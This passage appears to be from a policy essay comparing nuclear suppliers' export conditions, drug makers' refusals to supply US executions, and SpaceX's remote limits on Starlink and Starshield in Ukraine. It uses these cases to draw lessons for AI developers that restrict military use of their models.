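|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the buyer's sites | The developer can monitor requests | The developer sees nothing |
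| Consent to reprocessing | The developer can check each fine-tuning job | The user can retrain the model in private |
| Consent to retransfer | The developer can close resold accounts it finds | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Stopping the fuel | Use ends at once | The user loses only later versions |

Claude Gov is closer to the right-hand column because the Pentagon, like India with CIRUS, already has working equipment and depends on its supplier mainly for future deliveries.

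A developer can easily copy some of the nuclear suppliers' later practice. It can name the forbidden use, as Canada did when it excluded explosions, and, before the customer builds anything on its model, settle how it will verify compliance. Full-scope inspection is much less realistic, since no defence ministry would open all its AI systems to a company. A government might obtain such inspection from another government by treaty, though India refused a treaty of that kind for decades.

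AI suppliers would also find it harder to agree. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, but AI Frontiers notes that the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree, so a customer refused the best model can still do quite well with the second-best. Few countries exported reactors in 1974, and most of them joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group early. In AI, the Chinese developer Zhipu took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, and it published the weights. A suppliers' group for AI would need the leading Chinese developers from the start, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group operated without China until 2004.

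## Drug makers' refusal to supply US executions

Drug manufacturers are a closer precedent for AI developers than India's nuclear suppliers, which were governments. They are private companies that refuse to let a government use a product for a lawful purpose other than its accepted main one. Since 2011 they have tried to prevent the use of their drugs in US executions. By May 2016, all 25 companies with federal approval to make a potential execution drug opposed this use (Dyer 2016, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*). Yet American states executed 47 people in 2025, one more than in 2010, the last year before the companies began cutting off supply.

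### How the manufacturers restricted sales

States used to execute most prisoners with an anaesthetic, a paralytic that stopped their breathing, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. The usual anaesthetic was sodium thiopental, and Hospira, an Illinois company, was its only US manufacturer. According to the Associated Press's *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011), Hospira could make the drug only at a plant in Italy, and Italian authorities wanted proof that no state would ever use it in an execution. Hospira could not promise this on behalf of its wholesalers, so it discontinued the drug in January 2011, and hospitals lost a supplier too. The drug keeps for about two years and Hospira had made its last batch in 2009, so the states' stocks were due to expire in 2011.

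Many states turned to pentobarbital, a seizure drug that the Danish company Lundbeck made in Kansas. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Lundbeck asked 16 states not to use it for executions, and they ignored the request. In mid-2011 the company changed how it sold the drug, according to a press release that the campaign group Hands Off Cain republished as *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011). A single specialty pharmacy would ship every order, keeping the drug available to patients but refusing prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections. Corrections1 reported that Lundbeck had to approve each order and that every buyer had to sign a form promising not to resell the drug to prisons.

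The European Union added a legal control in December 2011, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* required exporters to get permission before sending pentobarbital, thiopental and similar anaesthetics abroad. These drugs have medical uses, so the EU did not ban their export outright, as it does for gallows and electric chairs. The control also put every European exporter under the same rules, so a company that refused to supply executions would not lose business to a less scrupulous European competitor.

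Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and announced its own restrictions the following May. Pfizer (2016) limited seven products to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, on condition that they did not resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patients' medical care. This let prison clinics keep buying the drugs, but a dishonest prison official could also get them for an execution by certifying falsely.

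A distribution contract extends a manufacturer's refusal to buyers it does not deal with directly. The manufacturer can stop supplying a wholesaler that breaks the contract, so a wholesaler that depends on Pfizer's other products has good reason to comply. But a prison that buys from the wholesaler may have no contract with the manufacturer, which would then need another legal ground to recover the drug. Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, admitted that his company "cannot make guarantees", according to The Hindu.

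### How the states got round the restrictions

The Death Penalty Information Center reports that when thiopental ran short in 2010, Arizona and California sought foreign suppliers, and Nebraska obtained a supply from India. These imports only postponed the problem, since Nebraska's supply was due to expire in 2012.

Other states bought the drugs from American distributors without saying what they were for. Arkansas and Nevada both did this, and the companies sued them.

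A compounding pharmacy, which mixes medicines to order, can prepare pentobarbital from raw ingredients, so manufacturers' contracts do not apply. Texas has relied on compounded pentobarbital for years. After Pfizer's announcement, an opponent of the death penalty quoted in America predicted that more states would turn to pharmacies willing to ignore their profession's ethical standards.

A pharmacy that isn't bound by a contract can still lose customers if they learn that it sells execution drugs, so states promise to keep their suppliers' names secret. Every state that executed someone in 2024 had a secrecy law, according to Law360's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes*. South Carolina is probably the clearest example of what such a law can do. Its officials had been unable to buy execution drugs for about a decade when the state passed a secrecy law in 2023. The state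 obtained pentobarbital within months and resumed executions in 2024.

Tennessee is now defending its secrecy law in court. On September 30, 2026, it tried to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of pentobarbital. Her lawyers want to examine the leftover vials to find out whether the drug had expired or been badly mixed or stored. ABC News' *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026) describes an affidavit in which an unnamed prison employee wrote that one supplier stopped communicating with the state in 2024 after its identity came out. The current supplier had "made it clear" that it would also leave if exposed, according to WRGA's *Tennessee warns executions could grind to a halt* (2026), and the employee doubted that Tennessee could find another. The state has an interest in making this risk sound serious, but the nearly $1.2 million it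 has spent on execution drugs since January 2023, reported in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026), also suggests that willing sellers are scarce.

Changing the drugs gave states time until the next manufacturer objected. *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill*, by the campaign group Reprieve, describes states turning to untested combinations of drugs from the few companies that had not yet restricted sales. In November 2017, Nebraska proposed a combination that included the opioid fentanyl, and Pfizer demanded its drugs back (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections*, 2017). Nebraska carried out its first execution with a new four-drug mixture in August 2018. Another manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, had sued unsuccessfully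 to stop it (Associated Press, 2018).

Other states stopped relying on drugs alone. In 2024 Alabama became the first to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas, and in March 2025 Louisiana used it to carry out its first execution in 15 years. South Carolina brought back the firing squad. Drug companies cannot block these methods. However, the Death Penalty Information Center (2025) reports that one nitrogen execution in Alabama lasted nearly 40 minutes and that a South Carolina firing squad apparently missed its target.

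### McKesson in Arkansas and Alvogen in Nevada

In April 2017 Arkansas planned to execute eight men in eleven days. One of the drugs was vecuronium bromide, a Pfizer paralytic that the state had bought from the wholesaler McKesson. A prison official arranged the purchase by text message. FindLaw reports that the McKesson salesman kept the messages and testified that the official never told him the drug was for executions. McKesson (2017) said the prison department had obtained the drug on the understanding that it was for medical use, and had then promised to return it. McKesson refunded the full price, but the department kept the drug.

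Two judges in Little Rock sided with McKesson within a week. The company dropped its first case after a federal court halted the executions for other reasons, then sued again when an appeals court let them proceed. McKesson won its second order on April 19, but the Arkansas Supreme Court suspended that order the next day. The state executed four of the eight men that month.

The lawsuit continued after the executions. In July, a lawyer for the state argued that McKesson had "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction", according to the Portland Press Herald. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the case in April 2018 because the drug had expired (Womack, 2018, *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc*.). McKesson did not stop any of the four executions and never established that it was entitled to the drug.

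Alvogen had more success in Nevada, which planned to execute Scott Dozier on July 11, 2018. Dozier had given up his appeals and wanted to die. The state had bought Alvogen's sedative midazolam through the distributor Cardinal Health. Alvogen's complaint, quoted by The Nevada Independent, accused officials of hiding from the distributor either an April letter about the drug or their plan to use it in an execution. Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez blocked the drug's use hours before the scheduled execution. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, she found in September that the state had acted in "bad faith" and used "subterfuge", and that officials had known all three manufacturers of their chosen drugs prohibited their use in executions.

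Nevada denied any deception and appealed, with support from 15 other states. Dozier killed himself in prison in 2019, before the Nevada Supreme Court ruled on whether Alvogen was entitled to stop the state. The companies took back their expired drugs in 2020 and gave refunds, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Battle over drugs for Nevada execution ends with no decision* reported. Nevada was left with no drugs to execute the roughly 80 people on its death row.

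Neither case produced a final ruling that other companies could rely on. The results differed mainly because Nevada's courts left the order in place and Arkansas's highest court did not. Delay also helped whichever side was ahead. Alvogen's midazolam was due to expire in January 2020, so Alvogen only needed to keep the order in place for about 18 months.

### How much did the refusals reduce executions?

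Executions fell after 2011, but they had been falling for more than a decade.

| Year | Executions in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1999 (modern peak) | 98 |
| 2010 | 46 |
| 2015 | 28 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| 2025 | 47 |

The United States carried out 213 executions from 2015 to 2024. Executions had already fallen by an average of 6.6% a year between 1999 and 2010. If that rate had continued, there would have been about 244 executions from 2015 to 2024, only 31 more than actually took place. This suggests that the refusals account for only a small part of the difference between 213 and the 460 executions there would have been if the number had stayed at its 2010 level of 46 a year. The estimate is crude, and starting from the peak year, 1999, makes the earlier decline look steeper.

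Juries had been sentencing fewer people to death, and more states had abolished the death penalty or paused executions. There were only 26 new death sentences in 2024, according to JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024). The pandemic also partly explains the very low figures for 2020 and 2021.

The effect is easier to see in individual states. South Carolina, Utah and Indiana all resumed executions in 2024 after pauses of more than ten years, although a lack of drugs was not necessarily the only reason for each pause. The refusals probably delayed many executions and prevented some, since prisoners such as Dozier died before they could be executed, but they did not end the death penalty in any state determined to keep it.

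The rise in 2025 came mostly from Florida, which executed 19 people, up from one the year before. *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the state's increase to Governor Ron DeSantis signing death warrants rapidly. Florida still uses three drugs, so the manufacturers' restrictions did not stop it from getting them. President Trump had also ordered his attorney general to ensure states had enough execution drugs. The pace outside Florida has been slower in 2026. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports that Florida had carried out a record 20 executions by November 20. The map's national count for 2022 to 2026 implies about 39 executions so far this year.

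### Should a company be able to block a lawful punishment?

The states argue that voters and legislatures chose the death penalty, courts reviewed each sentence, and a drug company should not undo the result. The 15 states that supported Nevada called the lawsuits a "procedural end-run around state laws", as quoted in Pahrump Valley Times' *15 states join Nevada in push to proceed with execution*. They also complained that campaigners were frightening suppliers with harassment and threats of boycotts. Arkansas's attorney general said that McKesson's request amounted to a stay of executions, which a wholesaler could not ordinarily seek.

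The companies reply that they make medicines to treat patients and should be free to choose their customers. McKesson feared that its reputation and sales would suffer if people associated its products with killing. In the Arkansas case, manufacturers also said the state was undermining lawful contracts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Big pharma sends powerful message to stop its drugs being used* (2017).

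The companies have the better argument about future sales, because a refusal to sell leaves the death sentence in place and a legislature can authorise another method, as Alabama's did. The states' argument is stronger once they own the drug, because the company is then asking a judge to stop an official act at the last minute. But that argument is much weaker if officials concealed the drug's purpose to get it. Nevada also argued that Alvogen had failed to impose the controls it was advertising to campaigners, Mother Jones reported in *A Second Manufacturer Just Told Nevada Not to Use its Drugs* (2018). The criticism of Alvogen's distribution system is fair, but it does little to excuse Nevada for taking advantage of the system's weaknesses.

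The companies' refusal may have made some executions worse by pushing states towards untested drugs and methods, though it is difficult to know how often this happened. The drugs the companies withheld were not clearly humane either. A federal review found "significant uncertainty" about whether pentobarbital causes unnecessary suffering, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026).

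### What carries over to AI models

The distribution contracts have the same weakness as an AI usage policy that reaches the customer through a cloud company or reseller. The Arkansas official's text messages worked much like a false account on Claude. If McKesson had been supplying a hosted model, it could have closed the account without asking a judge. Once a customer has the weights, the developer is in McKesson's position or a worse one, because weights, unlike the drug, do not expire after two years.

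Drug makers also found it much easier than AI developers to refuse together, because they faced similar public pressure and had almost nothing to lose. If 25 companies had each independently refused with probability 0.8, the chance of all of them refusing would have been 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. A state needs only a few vials for each execution, which is trivial business for a company that could pay $15 billion for Hospira. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, by contrast, its rivals could gain valuable contracts by accepting.

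States could also fall back on older technology, because killing a prisoner does not require a modern medicine. A military that wants the best AI has no alternative supplier comparable to a compounding pharmacy, although a downloadable model may be good enough for many tasks. This should give the leading AI developers more bargaining power than Pfizer had, if they all refuse.

Public exposure is one of the few pressures that still works on the states' remaining suppliers, which is why Tennessee is fighting over a vial label. An AI company that supplies a secret military or intelligence programme is already similarly protected from this pressure, because its employees and customers cannot object to a use they never hear about.

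## Starlink in Ukraine: a service the supplier can switch off

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, can remotely disable a product it has sold, whereas McKesson had to ask a judge to order the return of a drug that Arkansas had. SpaceX's Starlink service provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Customers buy a terminal, a small dish antenna that works only while SpaceX's network accepts its signal. In this respect, Starlink resembles a hosted AI model such as Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew within hours in June.

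Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since the early months of Russia's 2022 invasion. Russian troops used it too, without permission, until SpaceX cut many of them off in February 2026. In October the Ukrainian military's service was slowed, and nobody admitted ordering it.

### How SpaceX can limit a terminal

Each terminal identifies itself to the network, which needs the terminal's approximate location to connect it to a satellite. SpaceX can use this information to refuse service in a chosen area (geofencing), above a chosen speed, or to any terminal not on an approved list. SpaceX can do this without help from the shop that sold the terminal.

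| Limit | What SpaceX needs to know | Lawful users it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the terminal is | Ukrainian troops advancing into a blocked area |
| Speed | How fast it is moving | Ukrainian drones, and people in cars and trains |
| Approved list | Which terminals belong to lawful users | Anyone the list leaves out |

None of these limits depends on what a terminal is used for. A terminal travelling at 120 km/h could be on an attack drone or in an ambulance.

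### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink signal and ended up "washing ashore harmlessly", in the words of Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson's 2023 book originally said that Musk had ordered Starlink turned off to stop the attack.

Musk denied this, and Isaacson corrected himself within days. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access* quotes the correction that The Washington Post added to its extract from the book. In the corrected version, Musk had disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack began, and he refused when the Ukrainians discovered this and asked him to turn coverage on. Isaacson based his first version on conversations with Musk and the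 correction on what Musk "now says", so both depend heavily on Musk, who had a stake in how the events were described.

Musk argued that refusing a request is "meaningfully different" from making "a deliberate change to Starlink to thwart Ukraine", as quoted in *Elon Musk biographer admits suggestion SpaceX head blocked Ukraine drone attack*. According to DW's *Ukraine* (2023), he had feared that agreeing would make SpaceX complicit in a major escalation of the war. Snopes (2023) reported that Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that "civilians, children are being killed" because the service was unavailable.

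Musk's distinction is a reasonable way to judge responsibility, since a supplier has not taken away coverage it never offered. But the distinction made little difference to the drones' operators, who had planned the mission without knowing where coverage ended. Telling Ukraine's military about the boundary in advance would have prevented the failed mission, though Russia might then have learned where Ukraine had no signal.

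### The reported shut-off around Kherson

In July 2025 Reuters reported a second, more serious accusation, that Musk had cut off Ukrainian troops who already had service. Deccan Herald's copy of the report, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), cites three people familiar with the command. They said that Musk told a senior engineer, also in September 2022, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake.

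Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones suddenly went dark and that long-range artillery units that used Starlink to help aim struggled. Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*, a summary of the coverage, adds that staff deactivated more than 100 terminals and that Ukrainian troops failed to encircle Russian forces at the town of Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

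Reuters did not name its three sources, but accounts from people with knowledge of the order are good evidence. SpaceX's records of which terminals it served that month would probably show whether the report is right, but outsiders cannot see them. If Reuters is right, Musk had service cut off around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive, something he denied doing near Crimea.

### Limits on drones and the move to Starshield

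After the Crimea story, Musk said that Starlink's terms of service ban its use for offensive military action because it is a "civilian system", according to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company accepted military communications over Starlink but had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with it. The distinction between communication and offensive use is hard to apply in a war, because a soldier who sends a target's position to an artillery crew is doing both.

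In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. A government that pays for service can negotiate coverage beforehand, whereas Ukraine had been left to ask Musk for it during an attack.

SpaceX also developed Starshield, a separate service for government and national security customers that runs mainly on Starlink's satellites. The Pentagon is its biggest customer and has also bought its own satellites, including a spy network, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* describes two Space Force awards announced in May 2026, of $2.29 billion for communications and $4.16 billion for airborne tracking.

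Starshield moved some decisions about Ukraine to the US government, at least on paper. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that Ukraine asked the US government for more than $1 billion in funding and for permission to use the service over Russia. Ukraine evidently no longer thought Musk's consent would be enough.

### Russian terminals and the approved list

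SpaceX did not sell Starlink terminals to the Russian army, but smugglers brought thousands of them into Russia through the black market in Central Asia, according to TechSpot. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a Russian drone unit that was using Starlink in late 2025 to guide drones by video against vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in western Donbas.

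The Washington Times (2026) reports that SpaceX could not simply shut off Starlink along the front line, because Ukrainian troops depended on it there. SpaceX first imposed a speed limit that disconnected terminals moving faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, according to DroneXL (2026). Meduza reports that Ukrainian military terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield.

On February 1, 2026, Musk wrote that the steps against Russia's unauthorised use seemed to have worked. But many Russian units were still online, because a speed limit does not affect stationary terminals, such as those in trenches. Those units lost their connections on February 4 and 5, when SpaceX began refusing every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a government-approved list.

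The list worked because Ukraine's government could establish which terminals had Ukrainian users. SpaceX could identify each terminal, but could not tell whether its user was a Ukrainian medic or a Russian officer a few kilometres away. The Ukrainian army could identify its own equipment. Civilians had to verify theirs at a public service centre, free of charge, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*.

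Most of the evidence on the battlefield effect comes from Ukraine, which had an interest in reporting success. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia was attacking less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A Ukrainian officer interviewed in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026) said that Russian drone pilots were passing on information by radio and that he could intercept their messages.

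The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine then launched its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023 and retook more than 200 square kilometres. The timing suggests that the cut-off helped, but it can't show how much of the land Ukraine would have retaken anyway. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, agreed that the cut-off had helped worsen Russian communications. Its February 10 report also described Russian gains in and around Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk, so the Russian army could still advance in places without Starlink.

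Lawful users lost service too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told people who had submitted their details to allow up to 48 hours for their terminals to work again. Two days offline is dangerous for a unit under attack. Ukrainians in occupied towns could hardly visit a Ukrainian office to submit their details, so any who relied on Starlink presumably lost it.

How many lawful users lose service depends on how complete the list is. Suppose, for illustration, that lawful users have 200,000 terminals and Russian troops have 5,000. If the list leaves out 2% of the lawful terminals and includes 2% of the Russian ones, SpaceX cuts off 4,900 Russian terminals and 4,000 lawful ones. Most of the lawful terminals can be reconnected once the ministry corrects its list. A Russian unit could still capture a registered terminal or pay a Ukrainian to register one.

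Anthropic has had much less success against resellers in China, although it too can refuse service to anyone it identifies. A false Claude account is easy to replace, while a Russian unit that is cut off needs another dish and a way to get it onto the list. More importantly, Ukraine's government wanted to help SpaceX tell Ukrainian users from Russian ones, but China's government has no comparable reason to tell Anthropic which requests come from students and which from Alibaba.

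### Who slowed Ukraine's service in October 2026?

Ukraine's exemption from the February speed limit depended on Starshield, so whoever controlled Starshield could end the exemption. On October 14, Ukrainian drones began losing their connections above 160 km/h. At one point the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, according to Meduza.

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. The Pentagon's leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service "needed to be slowed", according to the Straits Times version. A senior US official denied that President Trump had made such a request. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits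 were up to the military or the president.

Five days after Musk's statement, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk. Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had ordered the limits (Gibson, 2026, *Pentagon denies restricting Ukraine's Starlink access amid report involving Elon Musk*).

The malfunction is the least convincing explanation. The 160 km/h threshold is almost exactly 100 miles per hour, a round number that an American engineer might choose but a fault would be unlikely to produce. Reuters and CBS could both be right if someone in the White House asked for a slowdown and Musk agreed without a formal order. *The October Starshield cutoff in Ukraine bypassed the Pentagon* (2026), an anonymous blog's summary of an Economist report, supports this version. According to the summary, SpaceX partly restored service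 only after the Pentagon warned the company that it was breaching its contract. If accurate, this would be important evidence that a government can buy real control, but a second-hand summary is weak support for that conclusion.

Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high fuel prices before the midterm elections, and his administration had been pressing Ukraine to stop them. The speed cap would not have stopped those attacks directly, since Starlink does not work over Russia. If somebody imposed the cap because of the refinery attacks, they were using Ukraine's dependence on Starlink in one part of the war to influence another.

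Musk also accused Ukraine of using civilian Starlink for lethal attacks and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Cook (2026), in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, called the remark "very strange". Beskrestnov said Starlink cut out at speeds as low as about 70 km/h over Ukraine and was no use for strikes beyond the immediate front line.

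Ukraine said on October 24 that it had regained full service (ABC News, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026). By November 12 the cap was back, according to Zoria (*The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026). SpaceX denied any change. Military sources told Myronyshena (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026) that by late November the limits covered only Russian-occupied land, which makes them even harder to explain as an accident.

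Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the cap made some of Ukraine's most-used drones fly at half their previous speed. Ukraine uses Starshield to strike targets up to 200 km behind the front. A 200 km flight takes about 38 minutes at 320 km/h and 75 minutes at 160 km/h, so Russian air defences have twice as long to shoot the drone down.

Interceptor drones were affected more because they have to catch fast targets. Zelensky said Russia's jet-powered drones were getting through to electrical substations because the interceptors lost their connection above 160 km/h. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 such attacks in November, 12 times the number in August. Andrii Biletskyi, a corps commander, said the October changes had affected military operations only briefly and harmed civilians more.

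### Should a company hold the switch?

SpaceX has a fair claim to decide what its satellites do. A company that supplies the connection for an attack may become a target, and its employees did not volunteer to take part in a war. Isaacson thought Musk was "probably" right that helping the drones reach Sevastopol would have caused a major war. A company can also act quickly, as SpaceX did when it cut off Russian troops days after Ukraine began preparing the approved list.

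But Musk was making foreign policy, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters could remove him. The US government was arming Ukraine in 2022, so if the Kherson report is true, his order worked against US policy without any public explanation. American forces also depend on Musk's company, and Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of an "enormous risk" to the United States if he had throttled Starshield (Carter, 2026, *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*).

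Government control is better in principle because Congress can question officials and demand records. In October, government control provided little accountability because the White House and Musk each attributed the decision to others. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, had to announce an investigation to find out who had made it. A contract could reduce this problem by naming the official who may order a restriction and requiring that official to notify the user in writing. Exceptions for emergencies would be reasonable, but when a cap lasts ten days, the official has plenty of time to sign a notice.

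Even a well-drafted contract would mainly protect the government that signed it. The Pentagon's agreement with SpaceX may stop Musk from interfering with Ukraine's service, but it does not stop the US government from doing so. With Starshield, Ukraine came to depend on the US government, SpaceX's largest customer, as well as on SpaceX itself.

Other governments have drawn the same conclusion about their own security. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said in November that European countries were "simply not able to protect our citizens" without these satellites. A US ally quoted in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) said, "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it."

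European countries are developing their own satellite networks, but slowly and at great expense. Ukraine has no real substitute for Starlink yet. Russia is building a network called Rassvet, which would connect the command vehicles of its Iskander missile units, among other users. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine has identified 49 Russian and Belarusian firms behind Rassvet, 23 of which face no sanctions from Ukraine's allies. If Rassvet works, SpaceX will not be able to repeat its February cut-off.
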